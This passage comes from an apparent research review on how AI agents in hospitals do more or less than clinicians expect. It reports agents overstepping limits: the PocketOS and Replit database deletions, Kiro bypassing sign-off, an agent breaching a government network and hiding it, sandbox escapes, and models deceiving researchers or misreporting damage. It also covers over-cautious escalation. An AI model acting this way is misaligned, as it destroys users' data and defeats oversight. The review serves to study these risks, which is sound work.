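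The interviewees wanted tests closer to the work itself. One gave the example of ordering a wheelchair, a task that involves many forms and passes between nurses, doctors and administrators. An agent might fill in every form correctly and still leave the wheelchair unordered, because the order also depends on insurance checks, available equipment and the patient's discharge plans. A doctor who saw the completed forms could easily believe the wheelchair had been ordered. High scores can also mislead because hospitals may never let a system diagnose patients alone, even if it scores 95% when tested on doing so.

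### Chat windows and old habits

Most people use chatbots before they use agents, and many agents have the same empty text box. Shome and colleagues studied how 31 people used agents. Most were frequent users of generative AI, and none were experienced with agents. In one-hour video sessions, each participant tried two tasks with either OpenAI's Operator or Manus, a general-purpose agent that controls its own computer. There were three possible tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants thought aloud as they worked and answered questions afterwards.

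The researchers identified five barriers. The agents did not work the way users imagined, presumed trust they had not earned, did not adapt to different styles of collaboration, communicated too much, and judged their own progress and limits badly. The first barrier is the most relevant to expected autonomy, and it included both overestimating and underestimating the agents.

Some participants broke a job into steps and typed in only the first, as one might with a chatbot, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. For others, the agent did far more than they had asked. One had expected to supply source material for her slides and was pleased when the agent did all the research itself. Another was annoyed that the agent had not asked about hotel rooms, including whether she wanted one bed or two. The hesitant "prompt gambling" described earlier is a sensible response to this unpredictability.

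When Operator needed users to sign in to Google Slides, it asked them to take over, using a button marked "Take Over", and then hand back control. Some participants misunderstood the request. They thought the agent had given up and wanted them to make the slides, and one complained, "You're throwing the job back at me".

Mistakes like these are hard to correct if the agent gives no sign that anything is wrong. Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not realise that it had failed. Some blamed the website, their own computer's security settings or themselves.

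Even so, they liked the agents. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, Manus averaged 90.6 for slides and Operator averaged 88.8 for holiday planning. Users can therefore be satisfied with an agent without understanding what it is doing, and a hospital that surveyed its staff only about satisfaction could miss the problem.

The study is limited as evidence about professionals because its participants were novices doing everyday tasks that the researchers had chosen to be simple. It also had no comparison group using a chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the confusion came from chatbot habits. A nurse who used the same agent every day would soon learn what "Take Over" meant, but it is less certain that she would learn to predict what the agent does in unusual cases.

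### Automation surprise among airline pilots

Airline pilots are a useful case because they receive formal training on their automation and then use it for thousands of hours. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots work with the flight management system, the computer that can steer an aircraft along a programmed route. In a questionnaire, they asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe incidents in which the system had surprised them. The 135 who replied had flown about 7,700 hours on average.

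Twenty-eight reports described "uncommanded" changes of mode. A mode is a setting that determines what the automation does, such as hold a particular rate of descent. If the aircraft's speed moved outside a safe range, the system could switch modes without any action by the crew, and the rate of climb or descent might change dramatically. The software was working as its designers intended, but the pilots had not expected it to change modes then.

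In other incidents the automation did nothing when pilots expected it to act. One crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 but had not changed the cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started descending, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. Once the pilots began the descent themselves, the computer brought the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

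Because pilots with a story to tell were probably more likely to reply, these counts show what kinds of surprise occur rather than how often. But in an earlier survey by the researcher Earl Wiener, about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the Boeing 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them, and the 737 pilots gave broadly similar answers. Sarter and Woods also put 20 experienced pilots through a simulated flight designed around known trouble spots. The pilots handled standard situations well, but the flight exposed gaps in their understanding that could matter in an unusual situation with little time to think.

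Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use the term "automation surprise" for cases in which an automated system acts, or fails to act, in a way its operators did not expect. An autonomy mismatch can exist for some time before the operator discovers it and is surprised. They found the risk greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator has an incomplete idea of how it works, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Most surprises had no serious consequences, but some contributed to accidents.

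### What carries over to agents

All three conditions apply to AI agents, though slightly differently. An agent normally acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, since a single request can start dozens of steps. At A3 on the clinical scale, the clinician may not have made any request.

Gaps in professionals' understanding of agents may be harder to close than pilots' gaps in understanding flight management systems. Those systems have a fixed set of modes, which an airline could in principle teach in full. In practice, training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a basic set and left pilots to learn the rest in service. An agent built on a language model has no complete list of behaviours to teach, and it may also change when the vendor updates it. Pilots had a mild form of this second problem. Their airline was running three slightly different versions of the software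 during the survey, and they often found that the computer rejected an entry because the required format differed between versions.

Agents have hidden modes as well. A coding agent may let a programmer choose between approving each command and letting it run commands without approval, and a careless instruction to tidy up a folder is much riskier in the second setting. In a hospital, the mode may be invisible because it depends on a rule about which cases need a signature. If the follow-up agent booked a scan for one patient but escalated the next patient's case because of an old cancer diagnosis, a clinician who did not know the rule would think the agent had changed its behaviour for no reason.

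Feedback is the condition that differs most between cockpits and AI agents. Cockpit displays gave pilots too little information, often in small mode labels that were easy to miss. The agents that Shome and colleagues tested could freeze silently, but they also produced long, uniform logs in which the important steps were hard to find, and more text would not fix that. Woods and Sarter distinguish between data that is available and data that people can readily notice and interpret. One unexpected order in the middle of a log of 200 routine actions is available but hard to notice.

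Unlike pilots, clinicians often have hours or days to correct a mistake in the work they might give to an agent, such as arranging follow-up. But pilots usually discovered a misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, like flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. A clinician supervising an agent often has nothing comparable to watch, as with the lung scan that nobody ordered.

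## What happens when an agent does more than the professional expected?

When an agent does more than its user expected, it may cause harm before the user knows there was a decision to make. Typically, the user gives a broad instruction to an agent that has more access than the task needs. The agent forms a plan that the user does not see, then takes an action that has an immediate effect. By the time the user finds out, the action is hard or impossible to undo.

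Suppose a clinic manager asks an agent to clear up duplicate bookings. She means the clinic's own list, but the agent can cancel any appointment in the hospital. It finds two CT scans for one patient in the same week, one booked by the clinic and one by the cancer department, and cancels the cancer department's scan. The manager sees only a message that the list is tidy. Within minutes, the booking system gives the slot to another patient, and nobody notices the mistake until the first patient arrives for the cancelled scan.

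The vague instruction would have done little harm if the agent had only been able to read the list. Even the wide access might have been harmless if cancellations had taken effect a day later, after someone had checked them. The best-documented real cases come from programming, perhaps because programmers were among the first to give agents this kind of access.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software that customers never see, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. Although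 nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

The agent needed an access token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed storage to be deleted. The agent sent Railway a single command, and about nine seconds later the production database that customers relied on was gone, along with the backups on the same volume. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time. If so, nine seconds was too short to notice the command, understand it and stop it.

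Several safeguards failed together. The agent's written rules banned destructive git commands, which alter the stored history of a project's code, unless the user asked for them. The wording of that rule does not cover deleting a storage volume, although its purpose plainly does. The rule was also only text that the model was supposed to follow. Crane had expected more protection because Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that could stop commands from altering or destroying a production environment.

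Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token to particular operations or environments. Responding for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Either way, Crane did not know that a token for managing domains could delete his database. Railway's website also delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. A customer who had used only the website would reasonably have expected two days to undo the mistake.

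PocketOS first restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars but the rental firms had no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. It later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), and Crane shared the news on 27 April. Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters, and it now applies the 48-hour delay to requests from programs too. The damage was much smaller than Crane's first account suggested, but he could not have repaired it himself.

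It is still unclear why the agent deleted the volume. When Crane asked, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. The explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command.

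### The Replit deletion

Nine months earlier, an agent made by the coding company Replit had deleted a live database during a trial by Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent deleted it during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to live systems, and after Lemkin had told it not to proceed without human approval (Fortune, 2025).

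Crane had unknowingly left a powerful key where an agent could find it. Lemkin had explicitly forbidden changes, so his expectation was much firmer. But his agent still had the technical access to make them, so the freeze worked only as long as the agent complied.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the database, would not work. He recovered the data manually anyway, and later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim. An agent that has just done something unexpected is an unreliable source on how bad the damage is. Replit responded by automatically separating databases under development from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

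### Patterns in 695 incidents

Deleted databases attract attention, so they may give a distorted picture of how agents overstep. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, looked for patterns in a much larger collection of incidents. They started with 3,754 records from two public repositories of AI incidents as of 17 June 2026, and searched for the names of 98 agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the linked news reports and kept 695.

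Wang and colleagues also checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over, and 23 of them qualified. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents in total, so the collection is far from complete. However, all 23 fitted the existing categories.

The researchers defined agents broadly enough to include companion chatbots, voice assistants and image editors. They rated an incident as low autonomy if the user was involved each time the system contributed (453 incidents). They rated it as high autonomy if the system took the lead while the user delegated, approved or observed (242 incidents). They then sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, revising the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. An incident can count under more than one mode.

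| Failure mode | Low-autonomy incidents | High-autonomy incidents | What changes as autonomy rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | People may also misjudge whose authority the agent's actions carry |
| Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 | Information passes through more hidden steps, so its source is harder to trace |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | The user loses sight of a whole course of work instead of a single action |
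| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | The user has to set limits in advance or stop the agent, and has fewer chances to correct it on the way |
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | The agent can overstep across several applications and affect other people |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | The agent carries an unnoticed error into its next steps |
| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | The user regains control only once the action has begun or finished |
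| Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | The agent keeps acting while someone tries to stop it |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | Someone must undo an action, which is harder than correcting a statement |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 | 13 | The agent's decisions move away from its goal, and only the accumulated results reveal it |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 | Permission granted for one purpose carries over into later actions |
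| Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 49 | 5 | People come to rely on the agent's judgement and actions, as well as on its emotional support |

Boundary violation, in which an agent does more than the user understood they had delegated, is the most common failure mode. It appears in 38% of low-autonomy incidents and 38% of high-autonomy ones. The lack of any timely chance to intervene appears in about 1% of low-autonomy incidents and 22% of high-autonomy ones. Taken at face value, greater autonomy left people much less able to stop a failure in time, but did not make overstepping a larger share of the failures.

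These percentages describe only publicly recorded cases, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of such differences. The kinds of violation also vary widely. At low autonomy, a student asked an image editor for a more professional headshot, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, though she could discard the picture. At high autonomy, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it spent about $31 of the journalist's money on a dozen.

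Other high-autonomy incidents show how hard it can be to see, stop or reverse an agent's work. One user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. A director at Meta saw an agent deleting her emails, but it kept going after she sent stop commands from her phone. By the time she reached her computer, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200. In another case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place. A similar error in a hospital could remove a patient from the waiting list for an operation, even if neither the patient nor their doctor had ever used the agent.

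People who misunderstand an agent's role can also misjudge what it has the authority to decide. An AI agent that answered customers' emails for Cursor under the name "Sam" attributed a login fault to a company policy that did not exist. Customers took this as an official statement, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that all 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy, so lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of a failure without ruling it out. This is a useful warning to anyone who treats an approval step as a complete solution. But they acknowledge that the finding partly reflects how they built the categories, which they derived from a collection with almost twice as many low-autonomy cases as high-autonomy ones. The high-autonomy cases also come mostly from recent years, so some of the contrast between the two levels may reflect differences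 between older and newer products. And since failures that an organisation catches internally rarely reach public repositories, the collection is probably a poor guide to what happens in hospitals.

### Unauthorised agents in hospitals

The available evidence suggests that many hospitals do not have a full list of the AI they run. In *Health care's emerging risk*, Bettelheim (2026) describes a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, 72% of whom said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without the IT department's formal approval. In the same survey, 28% of organisations had agents in regular use and another 44% were piloting or testing them.

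The survey was for Imprivata, a digital security company with an interest in the problem. The 72% also covers "AI tools or agents", so it may include staff who use an ordinary chatbot to draft letters. It measures how many officials know of unapproved deployments, not how many agents are acting unsupervised. Even so, an agent that a colleague has installed privately is an extreme mismatch, because the rest of the ward does not know it exists and so expects none of the actions it takes without asking.

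Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which a meeting agent made by the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary, which could not be retrieved once sent, to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Such products are meant to transcribe meetings and send out summaries, but doing so caused harm here because the discussion was confidential and the recipient list was out of date.

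### Regret without an error

An agent can overstep even when its work is good. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 undergraduate computer science students to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. The students had little experience with agents and had never used OpenClaw. The tasks were to find a payment deadline in a folder, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work and check which version of an assignment to submit. The researchers supplied invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5.

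The email task stood out because OpenClaw sent the message without showing it to the student first. Trust averaged 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. Students' desire for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65, compared with 2.85 or less for the other tasks. All 20 students mentioned the lack of a confirmation step. One admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it.

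Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without explicit authorisation. They distinguish it from automation surprise because the user understands what the agent did. Delegation regret also differs slightly from autonomy mismatch, because the researchers measured how much the students wanted to be asked rather than what they had expected the agent to do. A student who fully expected the email to be sent might still have regretted it. The quality of the work may also have contributed, since the students rated the email task the least successful of the five, at 3.70.

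High stakes did not produce the same reaction. The submission check had the highest stakes of the five tasks, but students' wish to be asked averaged only 2.40, probably because the agent only identified a file and the student could look at it before submitting anything. The email reached another person and could not be recalled. The study cannot separate the effects of these two features because the same task had both, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Smaller actions also caused some discomfort. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a new file without mentioning it.

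We cannot infer from a study of 20 students with invented documents how strongly clinicians would react. But the letter about the lung nodule in the earlier example has both features of the students' email, and a clinician might well object to it even if she agreed with every word. She would also have to answer the patient's questions about a letter she had not seen.

### Wide permission and models that exceed it

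An agent may do more than expected because it has wider permissions than the user realised, or because the model exceeds its permissions. The two can look the same to the user, but a hospital has to check for them differently. It can find excessive permissions by inspecting access rights before anything goes wrong, but it has to rely on tests and records of the model's behaviour to find a tendency to ignore limits.

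Amazon's coding agent Kiro is a fairly clear case of excessive permission. Wang and colleagues recount that an engineer assigned it to fix a bug in December 2025, and it inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Replit is closer to the other kind, because Lemkin had forbidden any changes. PocketOS combines the two. The token allowed the deletion, but the agent took that token from an unrelated file, and nobody had requested the deletion.

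Recent models still exceed their limits at times, though newer versions may do so less often. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the model was less likely to escape from a sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. The improvement appeared in controlled tests, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). In a case similar to a sandbox escape, an agent working in a test environment deleted PocketOS's live data.

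Such tests do not measure how often a model oversteps in ordinary work. For the previous version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported oversteps in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single model outputs) it monitored. The share of tasks affected could be higher, since one task may take hundreds of completions. Anthropic also found that the model overstepped to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. An agent may therefore be most likely to surprise its user when it meets an obstacle, as Cursor did with the login credential.

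In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. One reason was that it did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to Kobie (2026) in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Gangwar (2026) adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. People had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help, but a model can evidently get better at working alone without getting better at respecting limits.

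Such behaviour has also occurred outside a developer's tests. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending in Australia breached non-public parts of a government network with information on the country's universal health programme. It appeared to try to hide what it had done, according to a Cloud Security Alliance account that Bettelheim cites. Someone who asks for research on spending has little reason to expect a break-in, so they would not think to forbid one.

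Narrower access gives some protection against both causes, because a model inclined to use any key it finds can do less damage if the keys it can reach open very little. But it cannot prevent every surprise. The agent that emailed the professor needed permission to send email, and even with narrower access it would not have known that the student wanted to read the message first.

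## What happens when an agent does less than the professional expected?

When an agent does less than its user expected, the user usually loses some of the time it was supposed to save. A doctor who thinks the agent has booked a scan finds a draft waiting for her signature, or gets the case back with half the forms filled in. She then has to finish or check the work herself. Less often, nobody notices and the work stays undone, as with the missing order for the lung scan.

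### Too many questions

Coding agents often ask programmers for permission before they run a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 105 of them, the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the trouble. In 80 reports, the actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned on a "YOLO mode" that lets the agent do everything without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

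An agent that asks too often can do more than its user expects, because the user stops reading the questions or turns them off. The reports cannot show how common this is, since people who turn off the questions and have no trouble have nothing to report.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares commercial agents with the research literature, finds that users' only alternative to answering prompts is often to let another language model approve the agent's actions, with little or no control over how it decides. A long record of approvals is not good evidence that users are happy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

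### What German clinicians expect

*Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany, conducted between November 2025 and February 2026. The participants worked in university hospitals, other hospitals and outpatient care, and 18 of the 25 had more than ten years' experience. Each video interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and began with a standard briefing on agentic AI, followed by open questions about workload, responsibility, professional autonomy and well-being.

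Participants were more willing to delegate administrative work than clinical work. They said an agent might take over appointments, referrals, documentation, communication and discharge arrangements. They worried more about an agent acting alone when the work involved uncertainty, risk or professional judgement. Many hoped for more time with patients, and one physician thought losing routine work could make the job more meaningful again.

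But they also expected new work. Mache and colleagues call it "second-order workload", meaning work that comes from supervising the AI rather than from the task itself. Someone has to monitor the system, judge whether its actions were appropriate, find errors and step in when it can't handle a case. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," said one nurse. Another expected never to feel finished at the end of a shift, because the system would still be running and might need her.

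Both professions expected to delegate the action but keep the responsibility. Physicians talked mainly about answering for bad outcomes, and one said that a doctor could not tell a patient "The AI did it, not me." Nurses talked more about having to find and fix mistakes, since an unhappy patient would come to them, not the software. This expectation helps explain the second-order workload. A clinician who must answer for a letter has a reason to read it even if the agent is allowed to send it without her. Moving the agent from A2 to A3 on the clinical scale would then save her little work, because she would read the same letters after they went out instead of before.

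These were mostly expectations. Agents of this kind were not in routine use where the participants worked, and the researchers did not measure anyone's workload. The briefing had told participants that such systems start and coordinate actions by themselves, which may have prompted some of the worry about supervision. The participants had volunteered, so they may have had stronger views on AI than their colleagues.

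Nurses in China report something similar from experience, although with simpler tools. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses*, interviewed 34 nurses who had used AI at work for at least three months. The tools included general chatbots and AI built into hospital systems, such as early warning scores that flag deteriorating patients. The nurses valued the speed, and one said that an outline now took her a minute or two at most. But the chatbots invented references and the warning systems raised false alarms, so the nurses had to check both. One said that AI had removed none of their responsibilities and had brought "the added duty of monitoring AI for malfunctions". Some also found that managers raised their standards once AI made reports and presentations easier to produce, so part of the time saved went into more polished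 documents.

### When checking costs more than it saves

Whether an agent saves time overall depends on four quantities. Let t be the time a task takes by hand, r the time it takes to review the agent's version, e the share of versions that need correction, and f the average time it takes to correct one. If a person reviews everything, the average time saved per task is

t − r − e·f

Suppose a referral takes 6 minutes to do by hand and 4 minutes to review when an agent does it, and that one in ten of the agent's referrals needs a 15-minute correction. A correction can take longer than the original task because someone may first have to work out what the agent did and undo it. Corrections add an average of 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 minutes per referral, so the agent saves 6 − 4 − 1.5 = 0.5 minutes. If review takes 5 minutes, using the agent takes 0.5 minutes longer than doing the referral by hand.

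Even if the agent never made a mistake, a clinician who spent 4 minutes reading each referral would save only 2 of the original 6 minutes. To save much more, she would have to read less. If she reviewed only one referral in five, the average time spent on review and correction would fall to 0.2 × 5.5 = 1.1 minutes per referral, and she would save 4.9 minutes. But 10 of every 100 referrals would contain an error, and about 8 of those errors would go through unread. This calculation optimistically assumes that she catches every error in the referrals she reads.

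When an agent hands over whole cases, staff lose time in a different way, because they have to find out where the agent stopped as well as do the task. Suppose the task takes 6 minutes, finding where the agent stopped takes another 2, and nobody needs to check the cases the agent completes. Without the agent, 100 cases would take staff 600 minutes. If the agent hands over 30 of them, staff spend 240 minutes, but if it hands over 80, they spend 640. Such over-cautious escalation is a practical concern that came up in Utah's trial of an AI agent that renews prescriptions.

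An agent can still save a lot of time when a professional reviews all its work, if the task is slow to do by hand and the result is quick to check. The deep brain stimulation assistant in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* reportedly saved 10 of the usual 15 minutes per patient even with the clinician's review, probably because finding good settings takes much longer than judging proposed ones.

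That figure comes from one interviewee and was not measured. Duffley and colleagues tested an older programming aid, which supported clinicians' decisions but was not an agent. In their randomised trial, the aid cut the average first programming visit from 43.8 minutes to 27.4. Total programming time over six months did not differ significantly, so a saving at one visit may not last. Patients whose clinicians used the aid also improved more on a standard scale of movement symptoms, a benefit that time savings don't measure.

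### Measured review times

Several recent studies have timed clinicians as they review AI drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital who could start each reply from a draft or a blank page. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Kyoto in which 17 eye doctors wrote discharge summaries and referrals for six invented patients, with or without an AI draft. *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials* compared writing leaflets on jaw disorders without AI with reviewing AI versions.

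| Task | By hand | Reviewing and editing an AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients (Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues) | 2 min 37 s | 2 min 33 s |
| Discharge referrals (Takayama and colleagues) | about 2 min 50 s | about 3 min 43 s |
| Discharge summaries (Takayama and colleagues) | about 7 min 26 s | about 6 min 27 s |
| Patient leaflets (*Large language models versus expert clinicians*) | 18 min 30 s | 5 min 6 s |

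Only the leaflets showed a clear time saving. The difference for replies was negligible, and the two differences in Kyoto could be due to chance. Still, the pattern fits the formula. Reviewing a draft helped most with the slowest task and may have made referrals slower, since doctors could write those in under three minutes without a draft.

In the Dutch study, clinicians who kept a reasonable part of the draft spent less time writing (a median of 74 seconds instead of 88) but more time reading before they began (53 seconds instead of 34). Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, but in more than half of those they kept less than a tenth of its text. Replies were longer when clinicians kept more of the draft (54 words instead of 34), so patients may have got more for the same amount of the clinician's time. The comparison is imperfect because clinicians chose when to use a draft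 and may have done so for different kinds of message.

The Dutch data come from spring 2024, and the Kyoto trial used a small model from early 2025. Current models should need fewer corrections, but they do not make doctors read any faster, so review will probably become a larger part of the remaining work.

The share of drafts that need correction is harder to estimate. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, pairs of clinicians judged 292 AI summaries at a Dutch hospital in April 2025 without knowing who or what had written them. They fully trusted 85.3%, partly trusted 11.6% and rejected 3.1%. If every summary they did not fully trust needed correction, e would be about 0.15, and the saving of 0.5 minutes in the illustration would become a loss of about 0.2 minutes. That may be too pessimistic, since a reader can doubt a summary that is correct.

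Some AI tools add work without replacing any. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies. In one, radiologists took 23.1 minutes to read a prostate scan with AI and 15.7 minutes without it. In another, an alert system for sepsis in children raised staff's workload score from 43 to 57. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, generally lowered workload, but most of that evidence comes from volunteers keen to try them. None of the 21 studies used a validated questionnaire to measure the burden of checking the AI's output, so checking is a plausible but unproven explanation for the extra work.

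### Who stops using the tools

If a tool saves people too little work, they will probably stop using it eventually. The best recent figures are for AI scribes, which do much less by themselves than an agent does. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 598 British GPs. Forty per cent were using a scribe, and another 23% had used one and stopped.

Of the 136 who had stopped using a scribe, only 10% said that it had brought too little benefit. More cited a lack of support from their practice (32%) or legal and liability issues (28%), and 65% intended to use one again. A high abandonment rate therefore does not show that a tool did less than its users expected.

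Partial use may be a better sign. When one American academic health system gave its clinicians access to an AI scribe, about half tried it, and they used it for 20.1% of all visit notes, according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*. Some who gave up or used it only occasionally said editing the drafts took longer than their existing routine. Others found the drafts too wordy, or thought the tool unsuitable for patients with many complex problems. These clinicians seem to have estimated the time saved for themselves, and some kept the scribe for simpler visits.

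Their estimates may be wrong, though. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, data from the medical record system showed that frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on writing notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most of the clinicians surveyed said they saved hours a week on records outside clinic time. The two figures cover slightly different work and different groups of users, so both may be accurate. Correcting a note may also be less tiring than writing one from scratch, and clinicians could value that relief even if they saved little time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* similarly reports that in trials of AI-drafted replies, measured time savings were inconsistent but many clinicians felt less burdened.

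### Can caution harm patients?

The problems described so far affect staff, but an over-cautious agent can also harm patients. ICT&Health's *Healthcare needs AI agents but fears losing control* (2026) argues that health care is often more comfortable with familiar inefficiency and human error than with the possibility of an unfamiliar machine error. Hospitals are short of doctors and nurses, so patients wait longer when staff spend time on paperwork. Leaving a draft order unsigned for a week does little harm if the scan is due in six months, but it could matter if the patient has symptoms of cancer.

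Harm from delay is also easy to overlook, because a late signature looks like ordinary waiting. People also make mistakes when they do the work by hand. In the Dutch comparison of discharge summaries, the judges did not fully trust 4.5% of those written by physicians, though this was far better than the AI's 14.7%. Even so, an agent should be judged against the care patients actually receive, including its errors and waits, rather than against perfect care.

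The counterargument is that time savings show only that an agent would be useful if it were safe. A physician and AI researcher interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* said that taking humans out of the loop would need "serious evaluation", which nobody had yet done. The interviewee added that this would be especially difficult where several agents work together. In the Kyoto trial, the AI drafts that nobody reviewed were the fastest to produce but had the lowest quality. Review by doctors improved the drafts enough that they scored better in most respects than documents written by hand.

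How much evidence is enough depends on the consequences of a mistake. A professor of medicine in the same interviews thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in outpatient care, where staff can correct course at a follow-up visit, but not in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible. ICT&Health similarly distinguishes scheduling the wrong meeting from missing a diagnosis.

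An agent's caution is hardest to justify for frequent, reversible tasks that patients have to wait for. A hospital can test whether that caution is needed while people still approve every action, by recording how long drafts wait and how often clinicians change them. But even if clinicians checked 1,000 drafts carefully and found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. Most clinics would accept that rate for appointment reminders, but probably not for doses of a dangerous drug.

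## How does experience with an agent change trust and checking?

Most professionals learn about an agent by using it, and few ever count its errors over 1,000 drafts. What they learn affects how far they trust the agent and how carefully they check its work. Trust is an attitude and checking is a behaviour, so one can change without the other. For example, a doctor may be careful enough to read every line of a draft she expects to be right, or may sign one she doesn't trust because she is tired.

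### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than maximum trust. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do, rising and falling with its reliability at the task in hand. Trust can also be too coarse to distinguish between tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99% of appointment reminders right but only 80% of referrals. A nurse who trusts it "about 90%" with everything trusts it too little with reminders and too much with referrals, even though her overall impression is accurate.

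Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called the two corresponding errors of behaviour misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (relying on it too little). The nurse in the example might well make both errors on the same morning, by signing referrals unread and rewriting reminders that were fine.

With experience, a doctor probably learns how accurate an agent is faster than she learns when it will act alone, because every draft she reads gives her some evidence of its accuracy. But she may only discover its rule for acting alone in an unusual case.

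### One surprise, or none for months

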